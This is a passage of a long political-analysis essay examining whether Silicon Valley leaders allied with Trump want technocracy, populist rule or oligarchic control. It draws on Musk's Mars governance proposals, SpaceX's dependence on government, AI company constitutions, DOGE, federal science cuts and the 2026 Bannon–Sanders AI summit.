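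In Stanford eCorner's *When We Colonize Mars* (2015), a recorded conversation with the investor Steve Jurvetson, Musk proposed a direct democracy in which settlers vote on laws themselves. Laws would be limited to about 1,000 words, an idea Musk credited to Google co-founder Larry Page, and would expire unless the settlers renewed them. Passing a law might take 60 percent of the vote, and repealing one only 40 percent. Musk again predicted direct democracy on Mars in 2018, according to Fortune (2018). Daily Excelsior's *Musk believes Mars should have direct Democracy after Colonisation* reported that in December 2024 he wrote that "the Martians will decide how they are ruled" and again recommended direct democracy.

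The voting rule would let any 40 settlers in a colony of 100 block almost any regulation. If 60 settlers voted to cap the price of oxygen, the law would pass, but the other 40 could repeal it the next day. Only a law with more than 60 supporters would be safe. This would not be a technocracy, because experts would have no special authority. But it would suit whoever owned the oxygen supply, because the settlers would find it very hard to pass laws against the owner.

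Musk's company SpaceX has also tried to settle which laws would apply on Mars before anyone lives there to vote on them. Butts (2020), in *Yes Elon, There Is Space Law*, found that the terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, assert that no Earth nation's law governs Mars. A colonist who accepted these terms would live outside every existing legal system, in a settlement that SpaceX had built and supplied.

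Thiel says Musk has given up on Mars as a political project. In a 2025 interview quoted by Gizmodo, he said Musk concluded in 2024 that "the socialist U.S. government, the woke A.I. would follow you to Mars". Musk's recommendation that December shows he still had opinions about Martian government, though he may no longer have expected Mars to be an escape from the American one. He has since said SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon, as Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* reports. Thiel's account is secondhand, but its date fits with Musk's heavy spending in 2024 to help choose who would run the American government.

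### SpaceX and state symbiosis

Slobodian and Tarnoff use "state symbiosis" to describe mutual dependence between tech firms and governments. SpaceX is their clearest example. Musk founded it in 2002, and government contracts helped it grow. It then made reaching space cheap, which the government had failed to do. According to Brookings, the average launch cost was $50,000 per kilogram on NASA's Space Shuttle, compared with $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket.

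This lets the state launch more satellites, more often, and buy access to the more than 10,000 that SpaceX has already put up, which provide internet connections to remote homes and to soldiers in the field. Slobodian calls such services "sovereignty as a service", because a government rents abilities that people normally expect a sovereign state to have. The United States can do more in space with SpaceX than without it, so he disagrees with those who say that tech companies are hollowing out the state.

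The American government also becomes dependent on tech companies. According to Slobodian, SpaceX now provides almost all of its launch capacity and more than half of the world's. If Musk refused a mission, officials would have few other companies to call. Slobodian's example of the danger is Ukraine, where he says Musk crippled an attempted offensive in late 2022 by turning off Starlink for Ukrainian forces. Ukraine's voters and elected officials had no part in that decision.

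SpaceX depends on the government too, for contracts and permission to launch. When Trump threatened those contracts in June 2025, Musk said he would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. He took it back within hours. Slobodian thinks relationships like this can turn parasitic if one side gains too much, or break down if a government pushes a company too hard.

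Musk didn't need a theory of government to do any of this. Tarnoff himself attributes much of SpaceX's success to an ordinary capitalist drive to cut costs, and a company that cuts them by more than 90 percent will win most of the business regardless of its owner's views on democracy. SpaceX's engineers have the expertise, but Musk can make decisions like the one in Ukraine because he controls the company, so his power is that of an owner rather than a technocrat. State symbiosis is good evidence that a tech leader can acquire power over matters of state, but weaker evidence that he set out to get it.

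### AI companies with constitutions and tax plans

The heads of the leading AI companies have begun to write documents that resemble the work of governments. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the values it wants them to have and their order of priority when they conflict. OpenAI has proposed a public fund that would own part of the AI industry on behalf of citizens. Altman made a similar proposal in his 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and the government would divide the proceeds among all adults.

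These proposals rest on a stronger claim to expertise than those for seasteads or Mars. Anthropic's staff know more than legislators do about how Claude behaves, and their decisions affect what millions of people can learn or do with it. No voter approved the constitution. The company's power here is hard to attribute to expertise or ownership alone. It can write a constitution because it owns the model, but it could not write a sensible one without employees who understand the technology.

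Amodei backed Trump's opponent, and Altman made his tax proposal while he was still giving money to Democrats. This suggests that tech leaders can want to shape public policy without allying themselves with Trump's populist movement.

It is less clear that they want to govern. Only Congress could create Altman's tax or a national fund, and Amodei has asked for binding rules on companies like his own. People who want to escape public control don't normally ask for more of it, although a company that helps write the rules may get rules it likes. The Ideas Letter notes that Altman predicts AI will take people's jobs and promotes a basic income as the answer, while another of his ventures, Worldcoin, stands to profit. Slobodian says in Gultasli's interview that the public increasingly treats Altman and Amodei as if they were governing alongside Washington, but he ranks their companies as equal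 to the state or slightly below it.

### A few men and an industry

Five sets of writings cannot show what tech leaders as a group want. Yarvin and Srinivasan do not run any of the largest companies, and none of the texts is by Zuckerberg or Bezos. Ibled believes that Thiel's and Musk's stories about founders are typical of Silicon Valley's elite, but she studied only those two in depth. She also admits it is hard to know whether they believe what they say, since these stories help attract investors. Her point about their consistency is stronger, because both men have repeated the same themes for many years.

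The people who work for tech leaders often disagree with them. The Ideas Letter describes a 2023 study of political donations by 200,000 employees in 18 industries, in which tech workers were more liberal than those in any other field except arts and entertainment. The gap between them and their right-leaning bosses was wider than in all but two of the other industries. Non-technical staff at the same companies did not share the engineers' anti-establishment views, so the pattern depended on the work itself. Veblen hoped engineers would one day take industry away from its owners. Engineers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon have protested military and immigration contracts that their employers wanted. Critics who call the owners' ambitions "technocracy" are applying the word to a group that has often been in conflict with its own technical experts.

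Slobodian told Gultasli that Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos are not sovereigns and may not want to be. He thinks Musk's months in Washington showed that a tech chief is bad at governing and cannot win the public's consent, which elected politicians still have to secure. In his view, governments hand some of their technical functions to tech companies, and the companies leave governing to the politicians. If he is right, tech leaders have good reason to support a politician who can win elections, even one whose voters dislike experts.

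## The case that populist politics rules technocracy out

A politician who wins office by attacking experts may find it hard to put experts in charge afterward. Some people therefore see tech leaders' alliance with Trump as evidence that they aren't pursuing technocracy. They argue that technocracy gives people authority because of what they know, while populism gives it to the people's will and counts experts among the corrupt elite. On this view, a movement that wins an election as populist owes its power to voters who distrust experts, so handing decisions to experts would betray those voters and abandon the movement's own claim to govern.

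This argument is much better at showing that the tech leaders who joined the movement could not get technocracy this way than that they do not want it. Their support for Trump reveals what they want only if they chose an ally who suited their aims. They may have misjudged him, hoped to use him for one purpose and get around him on the rest, or cared more about taxes and regulation than about who governs. The claim that a populist movement would refuse to install expert rule doesn't depend on their motives, only on how the movement's voters and politicians would behave.

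That claim also doesn't account for voters who distrust only some experts. People who distrust epidemiologists may admire rocket engineers, so a populist government could dismiss some experts and promote others, as theorists of technopopulism would expect. The argument also applies only to rule by experts. If a government cannot replace a company's software, the company's owner has power that doesn't depend on voters respecting expertise.

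### Andreessen's quarrel with experts

The best evidence that some tech leaders do not want technocracy is their writing about experts. Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, nine months before he endorsed Trump. Its list of enemies includes bureaucracy, central planning and "the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", which it calls "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable". The manifesto begins with "We are being lied to", which Fortune (2023) described as "ur-populist".

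Andreessen's main argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge about what people need and what things cost to make is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. No central body can collect it all, but prices combine it without anyone being in charge. If Hayek was right, the technate of the 1930s would have failed even if brilliant, honest engineers had run it. This is a serious objection to the strong form of technocracy, but it is less persuasive against the weak form, because buyers know less than experts about some subjects. Someone choosing a heart drug, for example, can't tell from its price whether it works.

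After its first line, the manifesto is not very populist. Andreessen trusts the market to settle disputes and says little about the people's will. He writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", whereas populists usually blame people. He believes in "merit" and "radical competence" and thinks that more technology can solve any material problem. In Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares this outlook to what Hayek called the "religion of the engineers", except that its followers worship markets and AI instead of the state. Andreessen objects to authority based on a degree or an official post, but not to skill, which he thinks people prove by building things that others buy.

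He was more direct about politics in an interview soon after the 2024 election, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Asked whether America was a democracy or an oligarchy, he answered, "An oligarchy. Every society in history has been an oligarchy." He said that small groups can organize and large majorities cannot, so the idea that the people are in charge is "just a myth". He answered "Both" when his interviewer, Bari Weiss, asked whether he was a turncoat or had left a corrupt old elite for a new one.

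Populists could not accept this, because they assume that the people can rule once someone removes the elite. Andreessen shares the populists' enemies but expects another elite to replace them. His writings are good evidence that he does not want government by credentialed experts, but they give no reason to think he wants power to go to voters instead.

### Burnham's managers and the founders who read him

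In the same interview, Andreessen said James Burnham had helped him rebuild his view of politics. Burnham was an American philosopher who had been a follower of Leon Trotsky and later helped found the conservative magazine *National Review*. *The Managerial Revolution* (Burnham, 1941) argued that capitalists were losing power to a new ruling class of managers.

Burnham used an imaginary car company to explain whom he meant by managers. Its managers organize the materials, machines and workers to make the cars. Other executives set prices and arrange loans to make a profit. Financiers buy and merge companies, and stockholders collect dividends. The managers' work is technically necessary to make the cars, and so are some of the other executives' decisions, such as how many to make, but seeking a profit, merging companies and collecting dividends are not. As production grew more complicated,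 owners had stopped managing it themselves. Burnham expected the state to take over the major industries and the managers to rule by controlling the state. He counted government administrators and bureau heads as managers too.

Burnham classed technocracy as an ideology of this rising class, along with communism, fascism and, in a more primitive form, the New Deal. He thought Howard Scott's movement had failed partly because it said too openly who would be in charge. He also accused Veblen of confusing engineers with managers, writing that an engineer who directs nobody is just a highly skilled worker.

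Founders have used this theory to make a case for themselves. In *Burnham, Elon, and The Revenge of Entrepreneurial Capitalism*, Torenberg credits Andreessen with introducing him to the subject and argues that salaried managers in government and large companies own little of what they run, so they avoid risk and look for new problems to justify their jobs. In Torenberg's account, Musk took control of Twitter from such managers and returned it to an owner when he bought the company. If the same reasoning applies to Washington, civil servants are the technocrats, and a founder who fires them opposes technocracy.

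The description of civil servants is partly fair, since many hold their posts because of their training and voters cannot remove them. But Burnham is an awkward authority for founders to cite. He expected the change to be complete about fifty years after the First World War, with no private ownership of major industries. He thought owners who managed their own firms would survive only in small businesses, and he treated Henry Ford as a late exception. Musk owns and runs companies far larger than Ford's, so his career is evidence against the theory. Hanania, a political commentator, complains that Burnham's admirers on the right overlook "a series of confident predictions that turned out to be absolutely wrong".

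Even if Burnham had been right about managers, taking power from them would not return it to the public, and at Twitter it went to Musk. Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics* makes a similar point in Marxist terms, describing the tech right's aim as a "post-managerial capitalism". The founders' use of Burnham therefore supports the claim that they oppose technocracy, but it also suggests they prefer rule by owners.

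### Musk and Ramaswamy against unelected officials

Musk applied this hostility to the federal government in a *Wall Street Journal* article on November 20, 2024, written with Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotechnology entrepreneur who had run for the Republican presidential nomination. In Musk and Ramaswamy (2024), *The DOGE Plan to Reform Government*, they complained that "unelected bureaucrats" made most of the rules Americans live under. They called this "antidemocratic" and described themselves as "entrepreneurs, not politicians". Claremont Review of Books' *The Eruption of Mount Elon* attributes the same idea to Trump's supporters generally. In its account, earlier conservatives feared that voters' demands made government too big, while Trump's supporters think big government has taken control away from voters.

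The education historian Diane Ravitch (2024) reproduced the article on her blog in *Musk and Ramaswamy Plan to Cut the Federal Budget*, under the comment "Who elected them?" The plan relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court ruled that agencies may not settle major economic or political questions without clear authorization from Congress. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. DOGE would use lawyers inside the agencies and "advanced technology" to find regulations that went beyond these limits. Trump would stop enforcing those regulations and begin to repeal them. With fewer rules to enforce, agencies would need fewer people, and jobs would be cut at least in proportion to the rules.

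Musk and Ramaswamy said that the president owed deference to Congress, not officials. Yet they planned to act mainly through executive orders instead of new laws. They also thought the Supreme Court would probably let Trump withhold money that Congress had voted to spend, despite a 1974 law against it. They wanted to restore elected power, but largely the president's, which is closer to the populist idea of a single leader who expresses the people's will than to government by an elected legislature.

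In *DOGE and the Lure of Conservative Technocracy*, Andy Smarick, a senior fellow at the conservative Manhattan Institute, pointed out that two unelected men were using the article to complain about the influence of unelected officials. He wrote that they thought they were mocking the left's fondness for technocrats, but they showed that the right could also put its faith in clever "experts" freed from the limits of republican government.

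Musk and Ramaswamy could have answered that they would only advise, Trump would decide, and DOGE would close by July 4, 2026. That describes the weak form of technocracy. But the civil servants they attacked could have defended themselves in the same way, since they too are unelected people doing a task that elected officials gave them, in their case through laws that Congress passed. Smarick's criticism also weakens the argument that populism and technocracy are incompatible, because it shows that a populist president might bring experts in by recruiting them as enemies of the experts already there.

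Valovic (2025), in *What Is the Mainstream Media Missing About Elon Musk?*, called Musk's project technocracy. The editor of Naked Capitalism, who republished the article, replied that the term gave the project too much credit, because it suggests merit and Musk's team was "not very good at tech". That criticism concerns how well DOGE did its work. At least part of DOGE's claim to authority was still technocratic, since the article that announced it had promised "some of the sharpest technical and legal minds in America".

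### Vance and the two tribes

On March 18, 2025, Vice President Vance spoke at the American Dynamism Summit, a conference held by Andreessen's firm. A journalist had suggested that the "techno-optimists" and the "populist right" in Trump's coalition were in conflict. Vance (2025), in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, replied "as a proud member of both tribes" that this idea had a faulty premise. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* described the speech as an attempt to reconcile Musk's camp with that of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

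Vance argued that the same leaders had failed workers and inventors for forty years by making two mistakes about globalization. They assumed that America could design products while other countries made them, but the countries that did the manufacturing also became good at design. They also let companies rely on cheap labor by moving factories abroad or hiring immigrants. Vance called cheap labor "a crutch that inhibits innovation".

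An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A factory employs 100 people at $30 an hour, for a total of $3,000 an hour. A machine that costs $1,000 an hour would let 50 people do the same work, so the owner would buy it and cut his total cost to $2,500. But if he can hire 100 people abroad at $6 an hour, he pays $600 without the machine and $1,300 with it, so he doesn't buy it. Vance wanted tariffs and strict border enforcement to remove the option of cheap labor. The owner would then buy the machine at home, and each worker would produce more. Vance expected wages to rise as a result, which is why he said that populists and innovators "have the same enemy".

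The argument explains why expensive labor encourages invention, but it doesn't show that workers benefit. If the factory in the example doubles its sales, all 100 people can keep their jobs and may earn more, but if its sales stay the same, 50 of them have to leave. Vance used history to argue that workers do benefit, saying that cash machines had made bank tellers more productive and that more people now work in customer service in finance than before. AI makes his argument harder to defend, because a system that does a person's job for a few cents is also cheap labor, and closing the border doesn't keep it out.

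In *The reactionary right is not a monolith*, Farrell (2025) thought Vance's speech confirmed the problem it was meant to dismiss. When a politician repeatedly denies that a tension matters, he wrote, that is "excellent evidence that the tension is urgent and worrying". In his view, one part of the coalition wants a society with shared religious values and a stable way of life, while the other wants constant disruption. He also noted that Vance never mentioned Musk or DOGE.

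A denial is weak evidence by itself, since politicians deny false claims as well as true ones. Farrell cites stronger evidence from 2019 research by David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra, in which 87 percent of technology entrepreneurs supported free trade agreements and 56 percent wanted more immigration. Most also hoped that labor unions would lose influence. The survey covered the industry's founders in general, five years before many of the best-known ones backed Trump, so it may not describe the tech right. It still suggests that Vance was asking his audience to accept policies that many of their peers opposed. He struggled with the conflict himself that summer, when Congress considered barring states from regulating AI. "I could kinda go both ways on this," he told a podcast host, according to City Journal.

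In *How liberals lost tech*, an essay for The Argument, McGillis (2026) thinks that such accounts exaggerate the distance between the tech right and Trump's voters. Liberals tend to describe an alliance of convenience, in which investors put up with populism to get deregulation. McGillis agrees that this fits Andreessen and Horowitz, but for other technologists, he writes, populism is "the whole point". His main example is Thiel, who sees the universities, the Democratic Party and much of the tech industry as defenders of a stagnant status quo. In a 2020 email, Thiel described a "broken generational compact" that had left younger Americans worse off than their parents' generation.

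Thiel's hostility to established institutions is sincere and long-standing, and he resembles Trump's voters in this. If McGillis is right, Thiel is unlikely to want more power for the experts who run those institutions. But populism also involves faith in the people's judgment, which Thiel's 2009 essays lack, so it is unclear whether he shares the populists' remedy as well as their anger at the elite.

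Vance's speech and the replies to it are mostly about whether tech investors and populist voters want compatible policies. Even if they don't want compatible policies, populists may be unable to keep tech leaders from power. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (2026), a conservative article about the alliance of technologists and social conservatives, says that the alliance has collapsed and left tech priorities "firmly in the driver's seat". Its author once asked a Silicon Valley investor what small businesses AI would create, and the investor answered with AI replacements for call centers.

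### Cuts to scientific and statistical agencies

The Trump administration's treatment of government scientists is a more direct test of whether a populist government can be a technocracy. In 2025, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the government, 14 percent of all such employees at the end of 2024, according to *Science*'s analysis of official personnel records, quoted in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*. Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) reports that at 14 research agencies *Science* examined closely, 11 left for every one hired, for a net loss of 4,224.

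Research funding also fell. *The Unraveling of Public Science*, a report by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that science agencies committed $112.6 billion to project grants in fiscal 2025, 24.1 percent less than the year before. Trump then asked Congress for deep cuts in fiscal 2026, including half of NASA's science spending. Congress largely refused, but Government Executive (2026) reports that the administration still reduced science spending by canceling grants.

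These losses show that expertise gave federal employees little protection, but not that the administration singled out scientists. In 2025, 335,192 people left a federal workforce of roughly 2.3 million, or about one in seven employees overall. E&E News' *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies* reports that the science agencies' combined workforce shrank by nearly 12 percent between September 2024 and December 2025. The American Institute of Physics puts the fall in the whole civilian workforce since January 2025 at about 10 percent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology lost 17 percent of its staff. The administration's supporters say the cuts were necessary to reduce waste.

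Officials classed most of the scientists' departures as voluntary, but the Partnership thinks the administration probably caused many of them because employees feared dismissal or disagreed with its policies. Musk and Ramaswamy had planned for similar departures, predicting in their article that requiring staff to come to the office five days a week would produce "a wave of voluntary terminations that we welcome".

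The cuts to the statistical agencies are stronger evidence that the government disregarded expertise. These agencies measure unemployment, prices, crime and school results, and a government that based its decisions on evidence would need those measurements. Most of the 13 main agencies have lost between 20 and 30 percent of their staff since fiscal 2024, well above the average for the government, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). The report also warned of threats to the integrity of official statistics. In March 2025 the National Center for Education Statistics dismissed all but three of its employees, according to Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its 'basic mission'* (2025). The agencies had not recovered by the middle of 2026, when the association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found substantially fewer staff,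 less purchasing power and significant gaps in leadership.

Scott's technocrats wanted data on every purchase, but the government has cut its statisticians by a quarter. The cuts are good evidence that Trump's administration is not a technocracy in the sense of rule by experts. They are weaker evidence of what tech leaders want, because Trump and his budget officials had their own reasons to shrink the government. Musk's part in the cuts counts against the idea that he wanted to give the government's existing experts more authority, but he may still have wanted to replace them with his own engineers or with software.

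### Patrimonialism as a rival diagnosis

Some political scientists think the argument over technocracy and populism misses what is distinctive about Trump's government. In *The Assault on the State* (2024), Stephen Hanson and Jeffrey Kopstein describe a worldwide return of patrimonialism, the sociologist Max Weber's term for rule in which the leader treats the state as his own household. He gives posts and contracts to relatives, friends and loyal followers, and takes them away from people who displease him. Weber contrasted this with modern bureaucracy, in which officials qualify for their posts and follow written rules whoever is in power.

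The journalist Jonathan Rauch applied the idea of patrimonialism to Trump's second term in *The Atlantic* in February 2025. He argued that it is a style of governing more than a type of regime, and that its opposite is bureaucracy, not democracy, so an elected leader can govern this way and keep holding elections. Rauch thought such governments were vulnerable because they tend to be corrupt and incompetent, since a ruler who promotes people for loyalty loses those who know how to do the work.

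Trump's firing of Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fits this account well. On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported weak job growth and revised its earlier figures sharply downward. Trump fired her within hours and said, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged. The American Statistical Association includes her case in its record of pressures on federal statistics. A technocratic government would have asked whether the bureau's methods were sound. A populist could say she was part of an elite working against the people, so the case doesn't clearly separate populism from patrimonialism. Patrimonialism differs in that an official keeps her job by pleasing the ruler, even if her figures are wrong.

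Trump's relations with tech leaders distinguish better between the two explanations. Trump threatened Musk's government contracts during their feud in 2025 and gave him a science medal after they had reconciled. Musk's personal standing with the president had changed in between, but his knowledge of rockets and the voters' attitude to experts had not.

Patrimonialism explains who gets and keeps the top jobs better than it explains the mass cuts. We would expect a ruler who wants loyal servants to choose whom to fire, but many federal employees lost their jobs because of the office they worked in or how recently they had joined. Congress also kept funding science agencies against Trump's wishes, and a ruler who owned the state would not have needed to cancel the grants afterward.

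Patrimonialism gives a firmer reason than populism does for thinking that this alliance cannot produce rule by experts. A populist might accept experts whom his voters admire, but a patrimonial ruler can dismiss even popular ones if they contradict him. Much of tech owners' power, however, doesn't come from a government post. Trump removed McEntarfer in one day, and her deputy could take over, but he could not have replaced SpaceX's rockets nearly as quickly.

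## The case that populism shields wealth and control

Tech owners whose power doesn't depend on public trust in experts still need politicians who leave their property alone, tax it lightly and keep buying what they sell. Some critics think tech leaders wanted this from Trump. In their view, populist politicians win elections by turning voters against officials, migrants and universities, and tech owners benefit while the public is angry at someone else.

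Before the tech right emerged, political scientists had used versions of this idea to explain how a party can win votes for policies that mainly help the rich, and how the very rich keep their money in a democracy.

### Winning votes for an unpopular program

*Let them Eat Tweets* (Hacker and Pierson, 2020) calls the Republican Party's approach "plutocratic populism", meaning populist appeals joined to policies that mainly benefit the rich. *Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson* (Farrell, 2020) explains that the book starts with a problem the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt found in nineteenth-century European conservative parties. These parties represented landowners, but as more people gained the vote, the parties needed support from those who owned no land. They offered nationalism to the masses while protecting the property of the rich. British conservatives mostly kept the nationalism within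 democratic politics, but German conservatives encouraged demagogues they could not control, which helped prepare the way for the Nazis.

Inequality makes this problem harder. Pierson told the podcast host Grossmann that as inequality grows, the rich gain power, want policies further from what other citizens want, and become less comfortable with democracy. Hacker and Pierson describe three possible responses, according to the podcast directory Podchaser: a party can moderate its economic policies, stir up social divisions or undermine democracy. They think the Republicans have combined the last two. Because the party's own organization was weak, it relied on the National Rifle Association, conservative churches and Fox News to rouse voters. Farrell calls this "outrage outsourcing". It left the party dependent on groups that would not let it compromise.

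Suppose a party wants to cut taxes on large fortunes and pay for the cut by closing rural clinics. Of 100 voters, 10 would gain and 90 would lose, so a campaign about taxes and clinics would win only 10 votes. The party campaigns on immigration instead, and 45 of the 90 who would lose vote for it because they care more about immigration than about their clinic. It wins with 55 votes, tightens the border and cuts the tax. When the clinics close, its politicians say that migrants overcrowded them or that officials mismanaged them. If the 45 believe this, the party can win again.

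In this example, the election is a trade in which the 45 voters get the border policy they wanted and lose their clinics. Nobody has to deceive them during the election, but politicians deceive them later by blaming others for the closures. Critics who call populism a cover usually mean this later deception, but much of their evidence would fit an open trade equally well.

Hacker and Pierson's main example is Trump's first term. He ran in 2016 as more of an economic populist than his Republican rivals, and some of the party's wealthy backers feared he would not deliver large tax cuts. In 2017 he signed tax cuts that Hacker said totaled $2 trillion, and Hacker estimated that 80 percent of the permanent ones went to the top 1 percent. Republicans also came within one vote of repealing the Affordable Care Act, which had extended health insurance to millions. Both bills were unpopular. Grossmann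 objected that rising inequality seems to help the right at least as often as the left. Hacker accepted that people who lose from inequality don't reliably move left, but said his theory was about party leaders, who help decide which issues voters think about.

Farrell thinks this account credits the rich with too much control. Trump was not their first choice in 2016, and Democrats' decisions also affected which voters the Republicans could win. His objection applies even more strongly to tech leaders because, apart from Thiel, the best-known ones joined the movement eight years after it began. They cannot have created it as a cover, though they could still have used it as one.

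Musk also fits the model imperfectly. Hacker and Pierson describe rich donors who supply money and separate organizations that stir up outrage. Musk spends hundreds of millions of dollars on campaigns and also owns X, where much of the outrage circulates.

### Defending a fortune without populism

Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, defines an oligarch as someone who commands enough wealth to defend it politically, and oligarchy as the politics of that defense. Medieval oligarchs needed castles and private armies. In a modern state the law protects oligarchs' property, so the main threat to their wealth is taxation. In *Oligarchy in the U.S.A.*, Winters calls this arrangement "civil oligarchy" and the lawyers, accountants and lobbyists who serve it a "wealth defense industry".

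A client of this industry might pay a law firm up to $3 million for a letter arguing that a complicated transaction produced a loss he can deduct from his income. The letter is meant to discourage the tax authorities from challenging him. In 2003, a Senate investigation exposed a scheme in which the accounting firm KPMG helped 350 clients claim about $8.4 billion in fake losses, saving them an average of $8.3 million each in tax. Winters calculates that in 2007 the 400 Americans with the highest incomes paid less than 17 percent in income tax, while the merely affluent paid nearly 24 percent.

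None of this requires a populist. Winters writes that his theory "requires no conspiracies or backroom deals", because paid professionals do the work whoever is in office, and he thinks campaign donations are not the oligarchs' main tool. If lawyers and lobbyists can already keep a fortune safe, a tech owner most likely spends so much on a populist's election because a tax lawyer cannot get him a launch permit, a defense contract or a federal law that blocks state rules on AI. For tech leaders, then, control of policy matters to the argument at least as much as wealth does.

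Winters's definition is also broader than the usual one, which requires the rich to rule or to have decisive influence. He told Ocampo, a researcher at the Institute for Policy Studies, that democracy and oligarchy can exist together because the right to vote does not break up concentrated wealth. The United States has always been an oligarchy by this definition, so calling it one cannot show that the alliance with Trump changed anything.

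The political scientist Peter Hägel, who reviewed Winters's 2011 book *Oligarchy* for La Vie des idées, asked whether any society with large fortunes would not count as an oligarchy. He also thought Winters needed to prove that the rich act to defend their wealth, rather than assume it. Hägel expected democracy to change more fundamentally if billionaires began using their money to control policy beyond taxation. Winters had written that when American oligarchs enter government they do it "more for vanity than to rule". Musk's months at DOGE are harder to reconcile with that claim, and Ocampo describes Musk as having built "a parallel power structure inside the White House".

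### The same accusation from left and right

On September 15, 2026, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organized it. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). In March, Bannon had joined progressives, labor unions and religious groups in backing a declaration on AI. One of its five themes was "avoiding concentration of power", according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

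Sanders warned the audience that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and said that "when you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes". *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders also told the heads of AI companies to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want strict rules. Bannon, who spoke after him, said, "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore."

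Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the most advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and called for executive action. Sanders was preparing a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and to pause other advanced AI work until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A board of AI experts would advise the agency, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

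Sanders was therefore proposing the weak form of technocracy as a defense against what he called "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Bannon's remedy, executive action, depends on Trump, whom those oligarchs have spent two years courting. If Bannon is right about their influence, they are better placed to prevent executive action than any other remedy.

Bannon had been making the accusation since before Trump's second inauguration. He told NPR that Silicon Valley's oligarchs believed in "techno-feudalism" and not in self-government (Inskeep, 2025, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*). The term compares tech owners to medieval lords, whose power came from land that other people had to live and work on. Bannon's immediate quarrel with Musk was over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. Musk wanted to keep them, Bannon wanted to abolish them, and Trump sided with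 Musk. Bannon told *The New York Times* that month that the tech right were "100 percent oligarchs" and had come to Washington because they saw "the raw political power of this movement", according to Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting'*.

Bannon has not been consistent about who is using whom. He told Inskeep that executives were attending the inauguration as trophies, "because the Trump movement and President Trump broke them". Yet New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* quotes him complaining, "We've turned the nation over to them." When Inskeep asked what he would do if the oligarchs got the lower taxes they wanted, Bannon replied that his movement was "battle hardened" but did not say what it would do. He knows the coalition well, but he was also competing with Musk for influence over Trump, which gave him a reason to portray Musk as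 an intruder.

Other conservatives have made similar complaints. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a conference in September 2025 that AI threatened "the common man". His office's *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025) describes transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, as an ideology that seeks to concentrate power in a small elite. Hacker and Pierson's publisher names Hawley alongside Trump as a supposed populist whose party serves the rich. Under Hacker and Pierson's theory, Hawley's attack on the tech elite could itself be one of the appeals that keep voters loyal.

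John Ehrett's essay in The New Atlantis appeared under a line saying that social conservatives had been "taken for a ride". In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had offered them an alliance between technology and the family, saying technology would make it easier to work from home, lower the cost of education and spread wholesome content online. Ehrett reports that access to abortion pills and online gambling grew instead, and that the government's AI policy could hardly be further from what the public wants. He documents a bad bargain more than a trick, since nothing he lists suggests that tech leaders planned for abortion pills to spread. He thinks the alliance was bound to fail because the two sides had incompatible ideas of what a human being is.

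Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities and class, takes the feudal comparison further in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He thinks tech executives resemble the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, and that journalists are wrong to see them as paying court to Trump. He describes Trump, who has called for light supervision of AI, as "clearly cowed". As evidence, Kotkin points to the companies' hold on information and to their size, writing that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. But such comparisons set a company's total market value against a country's annual output, and neither figure measures who has power over whom.

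Kotkin's argument also implies that tech owners have little need for populists to protect them, since they would come out ahead whichever party governs. He points out that the industry still leans Democratic and that employees of leading AI firms had given Democrats $2 million by the summer, almost ten times what they gave Republicans. But employees' donations are weak evidence of what owners want. By Barrow's figure, Musk alone spent more than $400 million on Trump-aligned candidates in the 2026 midterms.

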